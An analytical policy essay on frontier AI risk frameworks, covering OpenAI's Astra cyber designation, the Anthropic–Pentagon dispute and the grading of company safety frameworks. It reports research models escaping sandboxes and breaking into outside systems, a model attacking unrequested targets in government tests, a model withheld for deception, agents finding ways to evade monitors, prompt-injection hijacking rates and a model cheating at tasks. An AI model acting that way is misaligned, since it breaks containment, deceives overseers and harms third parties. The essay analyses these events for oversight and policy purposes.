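OpenAI accepted the designation even though its definition refers to "many" hardened systems and the expert tests it described covered one browser and one operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and built working attacks. A company determined to avoid the label could have argued that two systems are not many.

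OpenAI also checked its evidence carefully. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. In case the model had seen the answers in training, OpenAI assembled 20 more recent flaws, and Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's best public model at the time. OpenAI had announced on 18 August that it would change the framework, but two weeks later it still applied the old definition without loosening it. Anthropic's change to its rule on insiders in May 2025, just before it had to meet that rule, looks worse by comparison.

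The judgement about safeguards is harder to follow. OpenAI wrote that they must "robustly prevent" malicious users from using Astra to attack hardened systems. In OpenAI's own test of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one attempt in twelve still succeeded against the model itself. Other layers, such as classifiers and bans on suspicious accounts, may stop most of these. The framework calls for a pass mark for each safeguard, but OpenAI did not state in the post what refusal rate would have been too low.

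OpenAI delayed Astra by a few weeks and restricted access to its most advanced cyber capabilities. Only a small group of testers got these at first, to be followed by members of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for defensive security work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that a broadly available version was coming soon, and that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work unrelated to security.

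The second danger was that Astra might attack something without anyone asking it to. OpenAI built decoy targets, based on the July incident, to test whether a model would try to attack the surrounding security systems when its assigned task was too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date".

The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, got a different result. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra carried out an attack nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, so it tested the model without its full protection, as OpenAI did in its decoy tests.

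Both sets of results could be correct, because they come from different situations. OpenAI had designed its test around the failure it had just suffered, so passing it gave little assurance about other failures. The institute's findings became public on 28 September, 25 days after the release began. OpenAI's framework gave the institute no power to delay the release, whatever it found. Still, most leading developers had kept the institute waiting for access in 2024, and it could now publicly contradict one of them with its own numbers.

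### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI said it restarted its largest training run on 28 August because new safety and security requirements were in place. On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could trivially use while evading its monitors. It fixed the faults and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October.

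The framework required a review in September because OpenAI had evidence that a safeguard was not working, but it did not require a pause. OpenAI went further than the framework required because a safeguard had failed. The framework anticipates such action when a new capability triggers a threshold, but no new capability had done so.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra does not fit the framework's levels neatly either. The model reportedly showed high levels of deception, which OpenAI treats as a research topic without a threshold. The framework does require that safeguards for a High or Critical model hold up even if the model tries to undermine them, so the decision was consistent with the text. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed in November that the company had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It did not specify which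 standard the model had failed or by how much.

Since then OpenAI has added rules outside the framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI described the full version as an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. By 18 November it counted safety cases among its new processes and required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and from there to the public. It had also decided to train frontier models without live internet access.

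One of the August rules is stricter than anything in the framework. Detectors now monitor a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. If these report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff get an urgent alert. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Such a rule would be hard to write into a treaty because it depends on the details of one company's systems.

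Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. Constantin (2026) says in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that it takes a fifth of the machine. OpenAI's own estimate is narrower. It puts monitoring at about 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models, with wide variation between tasks.

### Who decided, and what outsiders could check

Under the framework, a panel of OpenAI staff called the Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and its safeguards, but it only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members and chair, makes the final decision, and may act without the group. A committee of the board can review his decisions, and the board can reverse them. Presumably, Sam Altman or his delegate accepted the remaining risk of releasing Astra.

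OpenAI didn't mention the advisory group or the board committee in its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September. Readers can't tell from them whether any adviser objected, or whether the committee looked at the decision before the release. In November OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, although the framework had made the group responsible for reviewing every covered deployment.

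The July incident is an example of a company judging its own compliance. For models with High cyber ability, the framework requires safeguards against a misbehaving model before any "large-scale internal deployment". It also warns that a model able to get past isolation and monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. At the time, OpenAI monitored its employees' use of frontier models and its main training runs, but not every test in which models used tools. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had not monitored the model that escaped because it underestimated what the model could do.

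Whether this violated the framework depends on whether the model counted as High and whether a test counts as internal deployment. The advisory group settles doubts about which models the framework covers. OpenAI did not discuss the possible violation in the three posts, but it reported that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, so it had adequate protection and had not applied it to the test.

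Outsiders could check some things. Anyone could compare OpenAI's dated announcements with its public framework. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

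In November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get some of the same resources as the company's researchers, including unfinished models, source code and training data. OpenAI linked the arrangement to its promises under the White House accord. The agreements are an improvement, and give the evaluators much deeper access than published test results would. But the evaluators will study alignment, monitoring and the quality of OpenAI's tests. As ITPro describes their work, none of them will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold or may go on sale.

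A court might get further, because a judge can order a company to produce documents it would rather withhold. ITPro also reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The Preparedness Framework may matter less in such a case than it seems to. OpenAI keeps the separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal duties, and describes the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which can go beyond what the law requires. Violating the order to halt would therefore not necessarily break the law.

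### Whether the thresholds worked

Defenders of company thresholds can make a good case from Astra. Business Standard notes that the Critical level had "remained theoretical" until then. When Astra reached it, OpenAI told the public within a day of its first suspicion, applied the label, restricted the most dangerous abilities and paid for expensive monitoring. It later withheld a newer model altogether. No law or treaty on dangerous AI capabilities required any of this, and no international body could have reacted that quickly.

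OpenAI also slowed down while its closest rival, Anthropic, did not. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic had argued days earlier that its safeguards were good enough for it to carry on, and both companies were heading for stock market listings. OpenAI did not invoke its competitor clause in any of the three posts. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that when OpenAI proposed capability limits for the whole industry on 30 November, it cited its own pause, which it had chosen despite the competitive disadvantage and without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

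The cost is difficult to measure. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after the first warning and continued some development throughout, and the second pause lasted 11 days. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost far more, but only OpenAI could say how much. OpenAI also kept working on cyber models, and its *Safety* page lists the launch of GPT-6 Cyber, a product for cybersecurity work, on 5 November.

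Thresholds are supposed to give warning before harm occurs, but critics can point out that OpenAI's gave none in July. The company imposed its tightest controls on research after its agents had already broken into other companies' systems. It then judged the new controls good enough to restart its largest run, and another model escaped within a month. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

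On this evidence, OpenAI's thresholds worked better for guiding a model's release than for controlling what happened inside the company. This is partly due to their design, since a company can apply a capability threshold only to abilities it has noticed, and in July OpenAI had not noticed the relevant ones. Astra's designation went comparatively well because OpenAI had tested for the ability in question and had a release decision to make.

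A ban agreed between states would not necessarily have done better. Breaking into other people's computers is already a crime in the United States, and the law did not prevent an intrusion that OpenAI neither intended nor expected. A rule requiring continuous monitoring of every test, confirmed by inspectors, might have prevented it. This incident therefore supports outside verification more strongly than it supports a ban on a particular capability.

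A ban would, however, have changed who decided on 1 September whether OpenAI could continue with Astra. Under the Beijing statement's red line on cyberattacks, OpenAI would have needed someone else's permission, whereas its own framework required it only to satisfy itself that the safeguards were sufficient. It may well have been right about Astra, but a similar judgement it had made about its research systems four days earlier did not last the month.

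## Uneven coverage across companies and countries

Anthropic and OpenAI have published risk thresholds, but eight of the twenty organisations that signed the Seoul commitments had no published framework for severe risks at the last count. Some of China's strongest developers never signed. A red line agreed between states would apply to every developer in those states, including any that would prefer not to make written commitments. Anyone arguing that company thresholds can replace red lines has to explain why these gaps in coverage don't matter.

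### Who has published a framework

The Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their frameworks. METR (2025) listed twelve frameworks the following month. Nine came from American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The others came from Cohere, Naver and G42. xAI's framework was a draft until August. In June 2026 METR still counted twelve, although companies had revised their frameworks many times.

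METR names six signatories of the Seoul commitments that have published nothing: Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Inflection AI, and the Chinese companies 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Two more published something else. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung wrote a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. The commitments carry no penalty for missing the deadline.

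Mistral may have a framework that the public can't see. It signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers of the riskiest models to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) nevertheless ranks Mistral last of the nine developers it grades.

Laws are starting to fill some of the gaps. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, although nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. The Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Some of the work that defenders of self-regulation call voluntary is therefore preparation for legal duties.

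### Chinese developers

DeepSeek and Alibaba neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework, but both signed a domestic pledge, the AI Safety Commitments, as did Z.ai. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, published the pledge in 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines", test their models' reliability in fields such as healthcare, finance and law, look for security holes in their infrastructure, and assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields". None of the promises the Institute quotes sets a level of danger at which a company would hold a model back. One of the Institute's reviewers called such pledges "generic".

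China does have a document that resembles the Western frameworks. In July 2025 Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that trains its own models, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. Despite the name, these are capability thresholds for developers to apply, and no state has agreed to enforce them. The thresholds are a template for other companies, but a year later DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai still had no frameworks of their own.

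Chinese companies can answer that they follow their regulators. The binding national rules described in the index require AI providers to remove unlawful content, retrain the model where necessary and report the incident. A national standard on risk management covers weapons and loss of control, but it is voluntary. The Institute's reviewers call it "complete passivity" for a company to leave such dangers to the government. That seems too harsh, since supporters of red lines want companies to obey rules made by states. The weakness in the companies' answer is that China has not yet made its rules on these dangers binding.

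Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, also signed an October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. No leader of the other eight companies in the index signed. Although his is only one signature, it is a reason not to assume that companies without thresholds would oppose red lines.

### How graders scored the frameworks

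In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored the quality of all twelve frameworks. They drew 65 criteria from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A firm promise earned more than "may consider", because outsiders can hold a company only to what it has said it will do.

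Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. G42 followed with 24%, Meta with 21%, Google DeepMind with 20%, Microsoft and Amazon with 18% each, xAI and Nvidia with 16% each, Magic with 11%, Naver with 10% and Cohere with 8%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, so G42's third place deserves some caution. The study scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, from before the company withdrew its pledge to pause.

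It is fairer to compare AI companies with each other than with aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. A company that copied the best governance provisions of its peers would have scored 75% on governance, but the median was 20%. Companies have the least excuse for weak governance, because appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor requires no new science. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a risk officer's job in detail. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept.

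The Future of Life Institute assesses more than frameworks. For the latest edition, from July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence and a company survey up to 3 June. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the final grades are averages. The table compares the two gradings for those nine companies.

| Developer | Published framework | SaferAI score for framework | Institute's grade for frameworks | Institute's overall grade |
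|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | 21% | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | 16% | D | F |
| Z.ai | No | Not scored | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | Not scored | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | Not scored | F | F |
| Mistral | No | Not scored | F | F |

The two gradings agree on who is best, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems. Although the Institute used different graders, it took its framework indicators and much of its evidence from SaferAI. Its graders scored the worst framework only slightly above having none. xAI got a D for its framework, while Z.ai and Alibaba, which have no framework, got a D- for signing pledges and having safety teams.

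### What a grade says about conduct

SaferAI's researchers acknowledge the limits of grading documents. A company may do more or less in private than it promises in public. A framework also earns marks for having a threshold even if that threshold is badly chosen, for example if it is too high to catch anything.

The researchers give xAI as an example. The company's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released its model Grok 4, whose scores on cyberattack tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The final framework, published in August, left out these thresholds. xAI also released Grok 4 without a report of the model's test results, although the company had promised in its framework to share them.

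A high score from SaferAI can be a poor predictor of a company's conduct. OpenAI came second, and about seven months later its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that the company had not properly monitored. SaferAI's criteria give a company credit for describing its safeguards but can't show whether it applied them to a particular experiment.

The Institute's index tries to judge companies' conduct as well as their written policies, and sometimes finds that the two differ. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well on its wording, for example, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director who had written a critical memoir. The Institute can't verify most of what companies tell it. The index describes Anthropic and Meta as having "substantially implemented" their frameworks, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI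 as still working on theirs two years after Seoul, but no outsider has audited those descriptions.

A company's grade also depends on what is being measured. IBM, which has published no framework for severe risks, scored 95 out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities rate how much companies disclose about their models. xAI, which has a framework, scored 14. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average fell from 58 to 40 between 2024 and 2025, perhaps partly because the researchers added new criteria and companies. IBM's customers may know a lot about its training data but not what level of danger would make it stop developing a model.

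Gradings of documents still have a narrower use, because they show how much freedom a company has kept for itself, and repeating them would show whether it was keeping more. The SaferAI researchers found that some companies had weakened their promises without clear justification. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that reviewers for the Institute's index had likewise found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

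### Different stop levels and competitor clauses

Companies also disagree about how much harm counts as severe. OpenAI's framework covers harm to thousands of people or damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, while xAI's covers events that could kill more than a hundred people or cost over $1 billion. Californian law defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or damage above $1 billion. An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people would therefore be catastrophic under xAI's framework and Californian law but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The Institute's reviewers found no procedure linking xAI's thresholds to its release decisions, so its lower figure does not make it the strictest company.

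Competitor clauses can erase such differences, but only by making companies less cautious. Under OpenAI's clause, the most carefully written, the company may lower its required safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

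Google DeepMind considers rivals' less protected models when it judges remaining risk. Meta builds a similar comparison into part of its critical threshold, which covers models whose release would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model is less likely to meet that condition once a rival's model can enable the same catastrophe.

OpenAI may relax its ordinary rules only after confirming that a rival has been careless, so those rules continue to apply when it doesn't know. Anthropic's duty to delay may not apply in the same situation. OpenAI's clause is the better design, and other companies could adopt it on their own.

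Suppose three companies use the same test, scored from 0 to 100, of how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon. Each promises not to release a model that scores above its stop level until its safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests, which no company's safeguards do yet. Company A's stop level is 40, Company B's is 60 and Company C's is 90. A and B have competitor clauses. Each company has just trained a model that scores 75.

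| Company | Stop level | Competitor clause | May it release before C does? | May it release after C does? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | 60 | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | 90 | No | Yes | Yes |

C releases its model, as its own rule allows, and A and B may follow. The same thing happens with the next models, which score 88. The three companies have published limits of 40, 60 and 90, but the effective limit for all of them is 90, even though none has broken a promise. If a fourth company with no framework then releases a model that scores 95, A and B may follow it too, and only C is still bound by its own limit, the laxest of the three.

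As defenders of these clauses say, A and B may add little danger at first by following C, because a terrorist could already use C's model. But if C later improves its safeguards or withdraws the model, A's and B's models are still on sale, and a government has to persuade three companies instead of one. A condition like OpenAI's, that safeguards stay stronger than the rival's, doesn't help much in this case. If C blocks nothing, A could meet the condition with a filter that stops one dangerous request in ten. Only A's own judgement about the overall risk would prevent it from weakening its safeguards that far.

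Readers objected to these clauses even before companies used them. In *Two more disclaimers from both policies that worry me*, posted the week of the Paris deadline, a forum commenter asked whether the Seoul text had said that "we can abandon these promises if others are doing worse". It does not say so. OpenAI did not invoke its clause when it released Astra, so the worst outcome in the example is a possibility that companies have reserved but not acted on.

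### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the models. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral, the four companies in the index without frameworks, all publish open-weight models. So do some companies with frameworks, including Nvidia.

A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban an account, add a filter or withdraw the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that a company that releases its weights loses all of these powers over every downloaded copy. Tests done before release also lose much of their value, because they describe the original model and not the altered versions. In one experiment that Toh and Jain cite, researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters for less than $200.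 Another team did something similar with only about a hundred examples. Customers can also strip protections from a closed model if the developer lets them retrain it, but the developer may notice and cut them off.

Toh and Jain propose that regulators sort AI systems into three tiers. Small teaching models would be freely available to anyone, while only vetted users could access the most capable systems, through a controlled service. The stronger models in the middle tier would require registration, identity checks and monitoring. Toh and Jain accept that open weights have benefits, such as private use, independent auditing and less dependence on a few suppliers, and they would rule out publicly downloadable weights only in the top tier.

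A company could address some of this in its own framework. Meta requires its staff to record whether each frontier model is planned for internal use or for a limited, closed or open release. A safeguard that is adequate for a hosted service may be useless once outsiders have the weights, so a sensible framework would set a lower stop level for an open release.

Open models also pose a problem for competitor clauses because nobody can withdraw published weights. An unprotected open model would give rivals a lasting excuse to relax their own safeguards, whereas a company could end that excuse by withdrawing a model it hosts.

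### How much of the risk comes from the leaders

Defenders of company thresholds can reasonably reply that the most dangerous abilities appear first in a few laboratories, which also have the best frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic reached their highest published thresholds in 2026, and DeepSeek did not have a model in the top ten when the Institute chose its companies in April. A rule that applies to three or four firms could therefore address most of the danger.

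This is largely right for dangers that come from the strongest systems. If AI begins to improve itself without human control, it will probably do so first at a company with the best models and a lot of computing power, so it would make little difference that a smaller developer has no framework. But xAI, one of the leading American developers, received an F.

The reply is much weaker for help with weapons, because a model that can coach a novice remains dangerous after a better one appears. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The gap may have changed, and models with similar general ability can differ in what they know about biology, particularly if a developer removes dangerous material from the training data. But Anthropic added its special safeguards in May 2025, nineteen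 months ago. Even if open models trailed by a full year, some of them should by now be about as capable as the model that Anthropic thought it had to protect, and users can remove any safeguards built into them.

On that view, a threshold at a leading company mostly delays the spread of the ability and does not permanently limit who can get it. A delay of a few months can be valuable if governments use it to strengthen defences, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA or patching software.

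Evidence on how open models behave is mixed. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI hazards. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers who hid instructions in the material a model was reading took control of Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 2.3% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. But another closed Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated at assigned tasks in 62.8% of cases. Nvidia and Google both have frameworks, but neither kind of failure necessarily crosses their thresholds.

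The tracker also covers open models from Moonshot, a Chinese developer that is not among the twenty Seoul signatories, SaferAI's twelve companies or the Institute's nine. A red line would not automatically apply to Moonshot either. If only the United States and its allies agreed to one, it would not cover the Chinese developers that have published no frameworks, and people in the countries that signed could still download those developers' models.

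## Military and intelligence uses, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's framework scores highest in both gradings, but it has little bearing on how American intelligence and defence agencies have used the company's Claude models since 2024. Limits on military use are in contracts and usage policies instead. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two of these limits for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and the government tried to exclude the company from government business.

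### Why thresholds do not reach state programmes

The uplift tests behind company thresholds measure how much a model would help an attacker, usually assumed to be a criminal or a terrorist. They therefore don't cover a government agency that is a licensed customer acting under its own country's law.

Some state uses of AI also need only ordinary abilities. Suppose a security service lawfully holds travel, phone and bank records on a million people, and an analyst needs an hour to read one person's file. A hundred analysts working 2,000 hours a year would take five years to read them all. A language model could do it in days with the same ability it uses to summarise email, for which no company has a risk threshold.

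Companies adjust their safeguards for public bodies too. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Judge Rita Lin recounts the episode in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest public record of the Pentagon dispute.

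By January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon's work also permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Both lists of proposed red lines include cyberattacks, but they concern attacks that an AI system carries out largely on its own, a distinction that might matter little to a foreign government under attack.

Anthropic also could not check how the Pentagon used its models. On the commercial service, software monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a reduced monitor that records risk scores, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts either, and it can't alter a model or shut it down after delivery.

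Lin calls the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". That also weakens a stop condition, because a company that discovered a danger after delivery could only ask the customer to stop.

A state that dislikes a supplier's limits can get around them by buying from another supplier, building or adapting its own model, putting legal pressure on the company, or secretly breaking the contract. Under Executive Order 14409, American officials may examine a company's model before release, but the company has no matching right to see what agencies do with it afterwards.

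### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, extended the demand to the whole industry by ordering an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

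Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic called these its red lines, but they were terms a supplier offered a customer, and no state had agreed to them. The surveillance ban also protected only Americans.

Dario Amodei explained Anthropic's reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, between December and March. On weapons, he mainly argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

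If a later Claude could choose targets more reliably than soldiers do, much of the argument about weapons would disappear, but the Global Call's example would still forbid killing without meaningful human control. The argument about surveillance gets stronger as models improve.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that other suppliers had never raised them, and that no supplier would have a veto over the department.

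He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. De Mooy points out that the government has no other statutory power to make AI companies hand over their models.

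Amodei replied publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

The Pentagon had a reasonable case. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and a commander can hardly phone a supplier in the middle of an operation. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to obtain an exception. Joel Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier of essential AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. He was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump.

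Both sides therefore said that the government should make military decisions. They disagreed about whether existing law limited the government enough, which is a question for a legislature. Congress had not answered it, so Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about it over the terms of a contract.

### The government's measures

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence.

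The law Hegseth later cited lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of sensitive systems when an adversary might sabotage them. His department produced its reasons after the announcement. Michael's four-page memorandum is dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

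Agencies including the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission dropped Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026.

Officials kept dealing with Anthropic despite the dispute. In April senior White House staff discussed its new Mythos model with Amodei, and the National Security Agency was starting to use it, according to news reports that Lin cites. In June the government imposed the export controls that made Anthropic suspend its newest models. Four days after an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting, Amodei signed the White House accord alongside Trump.

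### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo, which The Information published and the government later submitted to the court, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". His description deserves somewhat less weight because he was writing about a rival on the day he lost the customer.

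OpenAI has since published limits much like the ones Anthropic would not drop. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's 8 July statement that its contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, or high-stakes automated decisions. These stated limits include one more restriction than Anthropic wanted.

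OpenAI's limits are hard to reconcile with Hegseth's order that every AI contract allow any lawful use. They might only restate what the Pentagon already considers unlawful. The Pentagon might instead have accepted limits from OpenAI that it refused from Anthropic, or the two companies might define terms such as "direct" and "mass" differently. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the contract. Anyone relying on OpenAI's limits also has to hope that OpenAI can see more of what the Pentagon does than Anthropic could.

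OpenAI does not claim that its contracts are enough. It supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses and wrote that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone".

The Pentagon found other suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the migration was nearly complete and that the department had begun using frontier models tuned for military work. Anthropic's refusal may have kept its own models out of two kinds of operation, but it did not stop the department from attempting either with other companies' models.

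### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March, because the government had relied on two procurement laws.

In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change it during an operation. After Anthropic produced evidence that it could not do so, government lawyers had argued instead that the company might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin found that the designation breached the law on supply chain risks, that the government had given Anthropic no fair process, and that it had punished the company for criticising it in public. The law gave Hegseth no power to order contractors to boycott Anthropic.

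The second case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges declined on 8 April to suspend the designation and ruled for the Pentagon by two to one on 25 September. In the April decision, they weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against court control of military purchasing during a war.

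The majority's reasoning matters for every company that builds limits into its models. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon thought the contract allowed. The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that under the 2018 law a risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

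Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy, while Katsas relied on restrictions inside the model. They seem to describe different products, but both can be right. Anthropic trains its models to refuse some requests, and it can't police a contract on a classified network. The company's difficulty is that Katsas treats the limits it can enforce as a risk.

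Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan from the Biden administration, told the court in October that the ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their complaint that "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could now lead to a designation. They probably overstate the effect, because the ruling doesn't concern safeguards on public products and poses little risk to companies that don't want defence work, although the best-funded developers do want it.

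For now, Anthropic has won before Lin and lost in the D.C. Circuit. Lin's ruling was still in force when the D.C. Circuit decided its case, and the designation under the 2018 law also stands. The Pentagon may therefore remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but other agencies may still buy it.

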